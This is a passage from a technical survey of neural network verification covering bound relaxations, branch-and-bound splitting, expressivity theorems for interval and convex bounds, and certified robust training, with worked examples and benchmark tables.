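*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) relaxes several neurons of the same layer together, usually in groups of three to five. The verifier first bounds sums and differences of the group's inputs, which excludes some corners of the box formed by their individual bounds. It then splits the remaining set into pieces on which every neuron in the group has a fixed state, extends each piece with the neurons' exact outputs, and encloses all the pieces in one convex set.

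In the running example, the two ReLU inputs are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. The sum |z1| + |z2| is twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so it is never more than 2. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, this gives the joint constraint

r1 + r2 ≤ ½(z1 + z2) + 1 = x1 + 1.

The two triangles together only give x1 + 2. With the joint constraint, the upper bound on y is 2.

A layer of 500 neurons contains more than 20 million groups of three, so the verifier can use only a small share of them. Computing the smallest convex set for even one group can take exponential time, so Müller and colleagues use a polynomial-time approximation instead. They proved robustness for up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, and up to 34% more on tanh networks.

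*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) instead links blocks of ReLUs with quadratic constraints. The conditions r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r(r − z) = 0 describe a ReLU exactly, but using them requires solving a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices that usually takes longer than a linear program.

### Splitting the input box

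A verifier can also keep its bounding method and apply it to smaller problems. In branch and bound, it bounds the whole problem first. If the proof fails, it splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, and repeats this for every case still undecided. The simplest way to create cases is to cut the input box into smaller boxes. In the steering example of Wang and colleagues, IBP's output range of [0,22] is too wide to prove that the steering angle never exceeds 20. Splitting the approach angle's range in half and combining the two output ranges gives [2,20], which proves the property.

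In the running example, suppose a small box has x1 ≤ 1 and x2 between b and b + s. IBP then bounds the two ReLUs by 1 + b + s and 1 − b, which add up to 2 + s. The error in the upper bound is therefore s, the width of the box in x2.

| Pieces per input | Boxes | IBP upper bound | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

Each time the error halves, the number of boxes quadruples. Most of these cuts are unnecessary, because the width of x1 does not affect the error. Cutting only x2 into four pieces also gives 2.5, with 4 boxes instead of 16.

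Choosing the right input is harder in a real network. ReluVal estimates how strongly each input can affect the output, multiplies this by the input's width, and splits the input with the largest product. In the running example, x1 affects the output most but causes none of the error, so the rule picks x1 and the upper bound stays at 4. Kern and colleagues describe this problem in general and instead propose scoring each input by how much splitting it would tighten the bounds on unstable neurons. In the example, their rule scores both inputs equally.

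Wang and colleagues prove that splitting the input box can make the IBP error as small as desired. If a verifier cuts each input's range into N equal pieces, the error is at most 2Lw/N, where w is the width of the original box and L is a constant that depends on the network. With d inputs, however, the verifier must check N^d boxes.

Splitting inputs is impractical for images, as the case of two linear layers shows. The IBP error is (|W||V| − |WV|)δ, a sum of separate contributions from each input's radius, so halving one input's range halves its contribution. If all d inputs contribute equally, one split reduces the error by a fraction 1/(2d), or 0.064% for a 784-pixel image. Twenty rounds of splitting produce about a million boxes but reduce the error on each by only 1.3%. Halving the error everywhere requires splitting every input once, which produces 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS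 Xu and about 10^236 for the image (2^d in general). If only a few inputs cause most of the error, far fewer boxes are enough.

### Input splitting on the aircraft networks

ACAS Xu suits input splitting because it has few inputs. ReluVal decided all ten of the original properties, including two on which Reluplex had timed out. Wang and colleagues report an average speedup of 200 times, but it was more than 4,700 times on one property, while on another the two tools took almost the same time. Over all ten properties, ReluVal ran for about 49 hours and Reluplex for more than 13 days, at least 6.4 times as long.

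They also compared symbolic intervals with plain IBP, using splitting in both cases. Symbolic intervals reduced the average number of successive splits by 49% and the running time by 99.99%. The figures are consistent because each further round of splitting can double the number of boxes, so 26 rounds can produce 8,192 times as many boxes as 13.

ReluVal's results for images were much weaker. On an MNIST network with 784 inputs, it proved robustness for 956 of 1,000 images when each pixel could change by one grey level out of 255, and for 721 when each could change by two. The share of images proved robust fell quickly towards zero for larger changes.

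Kern and colleagues tested their verifier DPNeurifyFV, which combines input splitting with linear bounds and fresh variables, on four ACAS Xu properties for all 45 networks. They ran every tool on one processor thread with a 60-second limit per problem. Among the other tools, ZoPE combines input splitting with zonotopes, and nnenum uses star sets.

| Verifier | Decided, out of 180 | Total seconds |
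|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 175 | 1,048 |
| ZoPE | 176 | 206 |
| DPNeurifyFV without fresh variables | 169 | 1,391 |
| DPNeurifyFV without its splitting rule | 177 | 346 |
| DPNeurifyFV | 178 | 53 |

Removing the fresh variables made DPNeurifyFV about 26 times slower, and this version decided the fewest problems. Computing each bound takes slightly longer with fresh variables, but the bounds are tighter, so the verifier needs many fewer splits.

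Linear bounds also help a verifier find violations. ReluVal tests the midpoint of each box, which in the running example is (0,0), where y = 0. DPNeurifyFV instead tests an input where its linear upper bound is largest. In the example, that bound is x1 + 2, so the verifier tests an input with x1 = 1. Every such input gives y = 2, the true maximum, which disproves the claim that y stays below 1.

### Splitting on neurons

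For images, a verifier usually splits on the state of an unstable neuron instead of on the inputs. One case assumes that the neuron is active and the other that it is inactive, so the ReLU is affine in both. The number of cases therefore depends on the number of unstable neurons. If 1% of the neurons are unstable in a network with seven hidden layers of 500 neurons, there are 35 unstable neurons and at most 2^35 (about 34 billion) combinations of states. Branch and bound rarely has to check them all, because it stops splitting a case as soon as a bound decides it.

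In the running example, three cases are enough to prove that y never exceeds 2. If r1 is inactive, y = r2, which is at most 2, so the verifier doesn't need to split on r2. If r1 is active, linear bounds still give an upper bound of 3 on y, so the verifier has to split on r2.

Neuron splitting does not help IBP here. With both neurons active, IBP still adds the intervals [0,2] and [0,2] and gets [0,4]. Linear bounds replace both neurons with their inputs, so y becomes 2·x1 and the upper bound falls to 2. The lower bound is −2 because the bounds cover the whole input box, including the parts where the neurons are not both active. To exclude those parts, the verifier must use the inequalities x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0.

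Earlier verifiers did this with linear programs. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build the inequalities into the linear bounds. To bound the output from below in a case where z ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βz from it for some β ≥ 0. This can only lower the expression, so any lower bound on the result is also valid for the output. In the running example, subtracting both inequalities with β = 1 gives

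2·x1 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 0,

which is the exact lower bound. As with the slopes in α-CROWN, every allowed value of β is sound, and the verifier searches for the best one by following the gradient. This search runs on graphics processors for many cases at once. Branch and bound with β-CROWN was up to 1,000 times as fast as with linear programs.

### Cutting away what is already proved

A failed proof attempt can still prove the claim on part of the input box. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 2.5 in the running example. The first linear bound, y ≤ x1 + 2, proves this only where x1 ≤ ½, so the verifier only has to check the remaining box, where x1 is in [½,1]. As the previous section showed, the linear upper bound there is 2.4, so the second pass completes the proof without splitting. Proving that y never exceeds 2.3 takes three passes.

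*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) adds this step to α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines α-CROWN, β-CROWN and branch and bound. Its relaxed clipping replaces the undecided part of a box with the smallest box around it. To find each input's new interval, the verifier sets the other inputs to the ends of their intervals that make a violation easiest, then solves for the values of this input that could still cause one.

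The fraction of an input's interval that remains is how far the bound misses its target, divided by how much this input alone can change the bound. In the example above, the bound misses by 0.5 and x1 can change it by 2, so a quarter of the interval remains. If 784 pixels contribute equally, a pixel's interval shrinks only when the bound misses by less than 1/784 of its total range. Relaxed clipping therefore has the same weakness in high dimensions as input splitting.

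Complete clipping avoids this by applying the inequality directly to each hidden neuron's bounds, without first enclosing the undecided part in a box. With one inequality, the algorithm needs only a single multiplier, which it finds exactly by sorting. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, the algorithm took 0.0028 seconds per round, while a general linear programming solver took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy.

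The table gives the results for ACAS Xu, where the verifier splits inputs. The times cover only the properties that each method proved.

| Method | Subproblems | Seconds | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 7,154,387 | 281 | 138 |
| Relaxed clipping | 3,124,100 | 151 | 139 |
| Relaxed clipping after each split | 2,557,715 | 150 | 139 |
| Complete clipping | 1,533,068 | 169 | 139 |

The baseline time appears to come from a 2024 competition report, so different hardware may explain part of the speedup. It cannot explain the smaller number of subproblems. Complete clipping needed the fewest subproblems but took slightly longer than relaxed clipping, because each subproblem requires more work. On a benchmark of neural controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96% and the time by 27%. On the nn4sys benchmark, it halved the number of subproblems but took 80% longer.

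*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) makes similar cuts with zonotopes. The output zonotope keeps the factors of the input box, so a condition on the output becomes an inequality on those factors. In the running example, the zonotope is y = 1 + ε_1 + ½ε_3 + ½ε_4, where ε_1 = x1. For y to exceed 2.5, ε_1 must exceed ½ even when the two error terms are at their largest. This leaves the same box as before, on which the zonotope's range is [0.8,2.4].

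On ACAS Xu, this refinement reduced the average number of subproblems by 59.6%, from 1,611 to 652. The longest verification time fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds on a laptop with a graphics processor, although the slowest single iteration took more than twice as long. Koller and colleagues decided 99.5% of the problems with and without the refinement. On safenlp, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, the refinement raised the share of decided problems from 80.8% to 89.2%.

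For image networks, Zhou and colleagues used neuron splitting with complete clipping. They also combined clipping with BICCOS, a verifier that adds joint constraints on several neurons to branch and bound. The table shows how many properties each combination proved and an upper limit on the number any verifier could prove.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With clipping | BICCOS | With clipping | Upper limit |
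|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Joint constraints and clipping both helped, and using them together worked best on all three benchmarks. The average time per proved property was between 6 and 17 seconds for every combination. The best combination still left up to 37 provable CIFAR-100 properties undecided within the time limit.

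## What each method can and cannot prove in principle

Different networks can compute the same function, and a method may bound one of them much more tightly than another. In the running example, IBP puts y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) in [0,4], although y never exceeds 2. The network

2 − ReLU(2 − y)

has the same output on the whole input box, because 2 − y is never negative there. IBP gives 2 − y the range [−2,2], the new ReLU cuts this to [0,2], and the final range is [0,2], which is exact.

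But adding this neuron requires already knowing the true maximum, and it gives exact bounds only on that box. With x1 limited to [½,1], the exact range is [1,2], but IBP still returns [0,2]. A network with tight bounds on every box in the input region would be more useful.

### Nearly exact intervals for any continuous function

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and every tolerance η > 0, there is a ReLU network whose IBP range is close to the range of f on every box in the region. If f ranges over [l, u] on a box, the network's IBP range lies inside [l − η, u + η] and contains [l + η, u − η]. When the box is a single point, IBP returns the network's output, so the network also approximates f to within η.

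They construct the network as follows.

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height η/2. Each slice is a function that equals 0 where f lies below the slice, η/2 where f lies above it, and follows f in between. The slices add up to f minus its minimum.
2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most η/2 between neighbouring grid points.
3. For each slice, take every grid rectangle on which f lies above the slice. Build a small "bump" network for each, which outputs 1 on the rectangle and falls to 0 before the next grid points.
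4. Add up the bumps for each slice and clip the sum at 1, using 1 − ReLU(1 − z). Multiply by η/2 and add up the slices.

Many bumps overlap, so IBP overestimates their sum, but clipping removes the excess. If f lies well above a slice on the whole box, the box fits inside one of that slice's rectangles, and IBP correctly returns exactly 1. If f lies well below the slice, IBP returns exactly 0. Only two slices near l and two near u can introduce errors, each of at most η/2, so each bound is off by at most η.

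*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations. The proof requires only a nondecreasing function that levels off on both sides, such as ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)). Compressing this function horizontally makes it nearly a step, and subtracting one such step from another gives a bump.

### What such a network costs

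For m inputs, one bump takes 10m − 3 ReLUs in the original construction and 4m + 2 in the newer one. With the newer construction, a bump for a 784-pixel image takes only 3,138 ReLUs, but the number of bumps can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, as the number of boxes does in input splitting.

No construction can be efficient for every network unless P = NP. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues show this by studying range approximation, the problem of finding, to within η, the minimum and maximum of a network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. If η is at least ½, the answer [½,½] is always close enough, but for every smaller η the problem is NP-hard and coNP-hard. Like Sälzer and Lange, they turn a 3-SAT formula into a network, but this network's maximum is above ½ + η if the formula is satisfiable and at most ½ − η if it is not, so estimating the maximum to within η is enough to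 tell whether the formula is satisfiable.

Suppose a fast procedure could convert any network into one that computes nearly the same function and has nearly exact IBP bounds. Running IBP on the result would solve range approximation, and therefore 3-SAT, in polynomial time. Starting from a network that is already robust does not make the conversion easy in general. Small networks with tight bounds may still exist for particular tasks, such as recognising digits.

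### Three points on a line

Some functions have no network with exact IBP bounds, whatever its size. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider a classifier whose output should be negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust around each point at every radius below 1. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes 1 − |x|, achieves this. But for every ReLU network that classifies these points correctly, IBP fails to prove robustness at some radius below 1.

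The function 1 − |x| can be written as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On [−a, a], both ReLUs range over [0, a], so the IBP lower bound is 1 − 2a, while the true minimum is 1 − a. IBP therefore cannot prove that the output is positive when ½ ≤ a < 1, even though it is.

The general proof considers a network that is robust at every radius below 1. Such a network changes sign at both −1 and 1, so by continuity it outputs 0 at both inputs. It is therefore not invertible, and somewhere inside it two different sets of values lead to the same result.

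If two pairs of numbers have the same sum, the point halfway between them has that sum too. In the example, the inputs −1 and 1 give the ReLU outputs (0,1) and (1,0), which both add up to 1, as does their midpoint (½,½). No input produces this midpoint, but the IBP box contains it once the input interval includes [−½,½], so the IBP output bounds must then include 0. A ReLU can also map two different values to the same result, but only if neither is positive, and then it maps everything between them to 0 as well.

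Mirman and colleagues prove, by going through the network one operation at a time, that the same thing happens in every ReLU network. If several inputs share an output, then some box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs has an IBP range that includes that output. In this example, that means some interval strictly inside [−1,1] has an IBP range that includes 0, although the true output is positive on the whole interval.

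### Why the two theorems are compatible

The slicing idea brings the three-point network closer to the limit. Cut |x| into slices of height h, where 1/h is a whole number, and compute slice k = 0, 1, 2, … as

h − ReLU(h − ReLU(x − kh) − ReLU(−x − kh)).

On [−a,a], IBP still counts both sides of zero, but the clipping corrects every slice entirely below a. Only the slice containing a can be too large, by at most h/2. IBP can then prove robustness around all three points at every radius below 1 − h/2.

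| Slice height h | Radius below which IBP succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 |

The approximation theorem guarantees networks that get arbitrarily close to 1, but the impossibility theorem rules out reaching it. If any gap separates the regions around the points, IBP can prove some network robust on all of those regions.

Both theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers use a finite set of floating-point numbers. A classifier can jump from positive to negative between two adjacent floating-point numbers, so the argument from continuity no longer applies. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that any target function, once rounded, has a floating-point network whose interval bounds are exact on every box in [−1,1]^d, where d is the number of inputs. Therefore, for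 every robust floating-point classifier, some network makes the same predictions and can be proved robust with IBP.

### One hidden layer

Even when there is a gap between the regions, there may be no ReLU network with one hidden layer that IBP can verify. Mirman and colleagues prove this for points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, where the required outputs alternate between −1 and 1. For any radius α up to 1, if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, IBP cannot prove that any such network gives the right sign within α of every point.

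For α = ½, the limit is nine points. The intervals around them are [1.5, 2.5], [3.5, 4.5] and so on up to [17.5, 18.5]. There is a gap of length 1 between neighboring intervals, but no number of neurons is enough.

Connecting the nine values with straight lines gives a function whose slope alternates between 1 and −1, with seven turns. If every neuron becomes active at some point and stays active to the right of it, the first line needs a neuron with slope 1, and each turn needs another with slope 2 or −2. Around the last point, these slopes add up to −1, but their absolute values add up to 15. On [17.5,18.5], the true output range is [−1.5,−0.5], while IBP returns [−8.5,6.5].

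Some neurons could be active to the left of their turning points instead, which would shift part of the excess to the first point. But Mirman and colleagues prove that the absolute slopes always sum to more than 2/α at one end or the other, and that the resulting IBP interval contains 0.

Deeper networks avoid this problem. The zigzag stays at least ½ away from 0 on all nine intervals, so a network from the approximation theorem with η below ½ is enough.

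### Which functions allow exact bounds

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, studied which piecewise linear functions can be represented by a network whose bounds are exact on every box. The table combines their results with the three-point theorem. "Multi-neuron" means relaxing all the neurons in a layer together.

| Function | IBP | CROWN | Triangle | Multi-neuron |
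|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, increasing or decreasing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One input, convex | Not always | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One input, any shape | Not always | Open | Open | Yes |
| max(x1, x2) | No | No | No | Yes |

For increasing functions, the network has to nest its ReLUs. Both ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) rise from 0 to 1 as x does. On [0,2], IBP gives [−1,2] for the difference and the exact range [0,1] for the nested version. A sum of nested steps can represent any increasing piecewise linear function, up to a constant. Each step is smallest at the left end of an interval and largest at the right, so adding their ranges introduces no error.

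The simplest convex function that IBP cannot analyze exactly is |x|. CROWN is exact when |x| is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), because on [−1,1] the two upper lines add up to ½(x + 1) + ½(1 − x) = 1, the true maximum. But |x| also equals 2·ReLU(x) − x, for which CROWN with slope 0 gives [−1,1], while the triangle relaxation still gives [0,1]. In general, a convex function with k bends has 2^k such one-layer versions, depending on which way each neuron opens. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them, but CROWN with slope 0 is exact for only one, so training would have fewer suitable networks to find.

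With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation is inexact for max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). On the unit square, its upper bound is ½(x1 + x2) + ½, which reaches 1.5 at (1,1), although the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no other ReLU network for max gives exact triangle bounds on every box. In any such network, there is a point on the line x1 = x2 near which every neuron either keeps its state or switches exactly on the line. On a small enough box around that point, the triangle bounds are no tighter than those for the formula above, which are also inexact there. The exact range of max can be found without any relaxation by evaluating it at the box's lower and upper corners, because max never decreases when an input increases.

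### Relaxing whole layers

A joint relaxation handles this maximum because it keeps the inputs separate. On the unit square it includes the bound ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which gives max(x1, x2) ≤ 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) extends this to the maximum of d inputs by comparing them one after another. The strongest layer-by-layer relaxation finds the exact bounds of the resulting network in a single case, while branch and bound with DeepPoly needs 2^(d−1) cases, or 524,288 for 20 inputs.

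But they also prove that this relaxation is inexact for some networks, and their proofs are formalised in Lean. One of their constructions has a single input x in [−1,1]. The first hidden layer computes r1 = ReLU(x + 1) and r2 = ReLU(x), and the rest of the network computes

|r1 − 1| + |r2 − ½|.

As x increases, the pair (r1, r2) moves from (0,0) to (1,0) and then to (2,1). The output is never below ½ on this path. Any convex set that contains both endpoints also contains their midpoint (1,½), where the output would be 0. A layer-by-layer relaxation cannot exclude this point later, so its lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the output can make this error arbitrarily large.

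Relaxing several layers together is still inexact for some networks if the relaxation covers only a fixed share of the network's depth. Mao, Zhang and Vechev show this by adding layers that pass their values on unchanged, until no group of jointly relaxed layers spans both halves of the network. Only a relaxation of all the layers at once is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original verification problem. A complete verifier based on convex relaxations therefore also needs another technique, such as splitting.

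They also prove that every continuous piecewise linear function can be written as a network that the layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly, but only on one input region chosen in advance. Their construction clips the output at its known minimum and maximum, as in the example at the start of this section. Even IBP can be exact in this sense for the maximum of x1 and x2, since IBP computes the exact range [0,1] for 1 − ReLU(1 − x2 − ReLU(x1 − x2)) on the unit square. The result therefore doesn't show that joint relaxations have an advantage over IBP.

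### From existence to training

These theorems establish which networks can exist, but not whether training will find them. Baader, Mirman and Vechev conclude that if training fails to produce a network that is both accurate and provable with IBP, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. Their theorem gives no way to tell which, and the networks it constructs are far too large to build for images.

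On CIFAR-10, according to Hwang and colleagues, ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy, while the best provably robust ones stay below 63%. Mirman and colleagues argue that their impossibility results help to explain such differences. The three-point theorem can help explain them only if regions with different labels touch, because otherwise the approximation theorem guarantees a suitable network. The one-layer theorem applies even when the regions don't touch, but image classifiers usually have more layers.

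The theorems are also little help in predicting how a verifier will perform on a particular trained network. A relaxation that is inexact on some boxes can still prove most of the properties of interest, as the triangle relaxation did in the previous section for the network with certified training.

Baader, Müller and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations could produce better networks, because more networks would have exact bounds. But they note that tighter relaxations also make the optimisation harder. No one yet knows how large a network must be to classify photographs accurately and still have tight IBP bounds.

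## Networks trained or built for tight interval bounds

Training can tighten IBP bounds by changing the network's weights. In the running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), setting both x2 weights to zero turns the output into 2·ReLU(x1), for which IBP returns the exact range [0,2]. But this also changes the function the network computes, so that at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 the output is 0 instead of 1. Training with a loss that depends on the IBP bounds similarly changes the function in exchange for tighter bounds.

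### Training on worst-case scores

The usual training loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy. For an input with correct class t, it equals

ln(1 + Σ exp(y_i − y_t)),

where the sum runs over all other classes i. It is close to 0 when the correct class leads every other class by a wide margin. For robustness, training should minimise the largest loss over the whole box around each input, but computing that is as hard as exact verification.

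Adversarial training estimates the worst-case loss by searching the box for an input with a high loss. The search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and puts it back into the box if it leaves. The estimate can be too low because the search may miss the worst input. IBP training instead replaces every difference y_i − y_t in the loss with its IBP upper bound. Since the loss grows with each difference, the result is at least the true worst-case loss.

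In the small robust network of Mao and colleagues from the first section, the wrong class's score stays at least 0.3 below the correct class's, but the IBP upper bound on the wrong score minus the correct score is 0.6. The true worst-case loss is therefore ln(1 + e^−0.3) = 0.55, while the IBP loss is ln(1 + e^0.6) = 1.04. Training can reduce the IBP loss by increasing the correct class's lead or by tightening the bound.

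IBP training is unstable if it starts at the full perturbation size. Gowal and colleagues therefore raised ε gradually and minimised

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (IBP loss),

lowering κ from 1 to 0 as ε grew. According to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, this increase took hundreds of passes through the training data. The initialisation of Shi and colleagues later shortened it. With that method, Mao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for one ordinary pass, 80 passes with rising ε, and 80 more at the final value.

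They also proved that, in a deep linear network, the part of the gradient that IBP training adds to ordinary training never lowers τ. The proof assumes that τ is the same for every input and output, and that a weight change affects the IBP radii at least twice as much, in relative terms, as the exact radii. In a three-layer convolutional network, IBP training raised τ to as much as 0.98.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

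CROWN or zonotopes can replace IBP in this loss. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that training with tighter bounds can give worse results, even though such bounds should bring the loss closer to the true worst case and leave the network freer to fit the data. They trained the same convolutional MNIST network with five bounding methods, then certified each network at ε = 0.3 with the method used to train it.

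The tightness score is the area under the curve of certified accuracy across many perturbation sizes for one ordinarily trained network, so a higher score means tighter bounds. hBox keeps affine formulas but gives every unstable neuron the constant bounds 0 and u.

| Bounds used in training | Tightness score | Continuous | Sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Low | 86.8% |
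| hBox | 1.76 | No | Low | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | High | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | High | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | High | 70.2% |

IBP had the loosest bounds but produced the best network. It also did best in almost all the other tests, although CROWN-IBP was slightly ahead on one Fashion-MNIST network (41.1% against 40.4%).

At least for hBox, the failure must come from the search for good weights. Its bounds are never looser than IBP's, so it certifies every input that IBP certifies on the same network. With a perfect optimiser, training with hBox would therefore do at least as well as training with IBP. Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure to jumps in the loss and to what they call sensitivity.

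A bound can jump even in a network with one trainable weight w. Suppose the output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1,1]. For w between −1 and 1, the true minimum is 1, and IBP returns this value. CROWN's area rule uses a lower line of slope 0 when w is at most 0, which also gives 1. When w exceeds 0, the rule switches to slope 1 and the bound becomes w. The bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes 0, and the gradient on either side does not reflect this drop. In hBox, jumps occur where a neuron becomes active on the whole box, because an exact formula replaces its constant bounds.

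DeepZ has no jumps, since its parallelogram narrows to a single line as a neuron becomes stable. Its weakness is sensitivity. Suppose training moves the first-layer weights by a distance δ in a fixed direction. Every IBP bound is then a piecewise linear function of δ. DeepZ and CROWN also multiply by u/(u − l) at unstable neurons, and both u and l depend on δ. After h hidden layers of M neurons, the bounds are ratios of polynomials in δ whose degree can reach

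2 · 3^(h−1) · M^h,

or 18 million for three layers of 100 neurons. This is only an upper limit, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

To test the effect of jumps more directly, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP. Widening each interval by 1 on both sides before every ReLU reduced certified accuracy to 80.0%. They then varied the widening between 0 and 1 in a sawtooth pattern, which is never looser than the constant widening but adds jumps. Accuracy was 81.8% with one jump per unit and 57.0% with 1,000. When the widening was at most 0.01, even 1,000 jumps per unit did no harm. Jumps can therefore harm training, but only if they are large and frequent enough.

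The tighter methods proved difficult to repair. Keeping CROWN's lower slope at 1 stops it from switching but creates new jumps where neurons become inactive. Removing those jumps too makes the bounds much looser. Training with either version produced worse networks than training with CROWN, and none of the modifications beat IBP.

Sungyoon Lee and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the smoothness of the loss. Jovanović and colleagues object that its theorems assume a limited rate of change, which excludes every method with jumps. The tightness scores were measured on an ordinarily trained network and may not hold for networks trained differently. On IBP-trained networks, for example, CROWN with the area rule can be looser than IBP, as an earlier section showed.

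### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tried to remove the jumps in the loss by minimising its average over weights drawn from a normal distribution around the current weights. This average is continuous and differentiable for any loss that does not grow too fast. More smoothing removes more of the bad local optima, but too much also flattens the good ones.

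The average takes too much computation to calculate exactly. The first method for estimating it, PGPE, shifts the weights forwards and backwards along 128 random directions and compares the losses. PGPE needs no gradients, so it works even with bounds that cannot be differentiated. The table compares it with ordinary gradient descent on a three-layer network. DeepPoly gives the same bounds as CROWN. A complete verifier certified all the networks.

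| Data set | ε | IBP, ordinary | DeepPoly, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

IBP performs best in every row under ordinary training, so loose certification bounds do not explain the paradox. When smoothing is added, DeepPoly performs best in every row, which supports the optimisation explanation. However, smoothed DeepPoly beats ordinary IBP only at the two smaller perturbation sizes.

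Their second estimate averages the gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights and is up to 40 times as fast. It made DeepPoly training practical on a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters, where certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 reached 59.34%, compared with 56.36% for the best IBP-based method tested. On a smaller five-layer network, DeepPoly reached 53.16% without any smoothing, while IBP reached 45.36%, so the paradox does not hold in every case. DeepPoly still takes too much computation for the 17-million-parameter network on which researchers usually compare training methods. Balauca and colleagues leave open whether jumps and sensitivity fully explain the paradox.

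### What high propagation tightness costs

IBP training lowers standard accuracy, which is accuracy on unperturbed images. Mao and colleagues compared τ and accuracy for five training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. COLT runs attacks inside enclosures of hidden layers, IBP-R adds a lightly weighted penalty on IBP bounds to adversarial training, and SABR applies IBP to only part of the input box. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

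| Training | ε | τ | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
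| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both perturbation sizes, standard accuracy falls as τ rises. Certified accuracy is highest at low τ when ε = 2/255 (IBP-R and COLT, both below 0.04) and at high τ when ε = 8/255 (SABR and IBP, both at least 0.95). Differences in verifiers and settings may explain some of the gaps, but probably not this reversal.

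COLT can have a τ of 0.009 and a certified accuracy of 60.7% because researchers certify these networks with tighter bounds and splitting, not with IBP. The network only has to be easy enough for that verifier to certify, and networks trained purely on attacks usually are not. In *CTBENCH*, a PGD-trained network withstood attacks on 72.41% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255, but the verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, could certify 1.2% of 500 images on a similar network.

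Extra depth helps IBP training only up to a point. Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. This share rose up to seven layers and then fell, while propagation tightness τ did the opposite. Bounds at initialization loosen exponentially with depth, so training has to restrict a deeper network's weights more severely.

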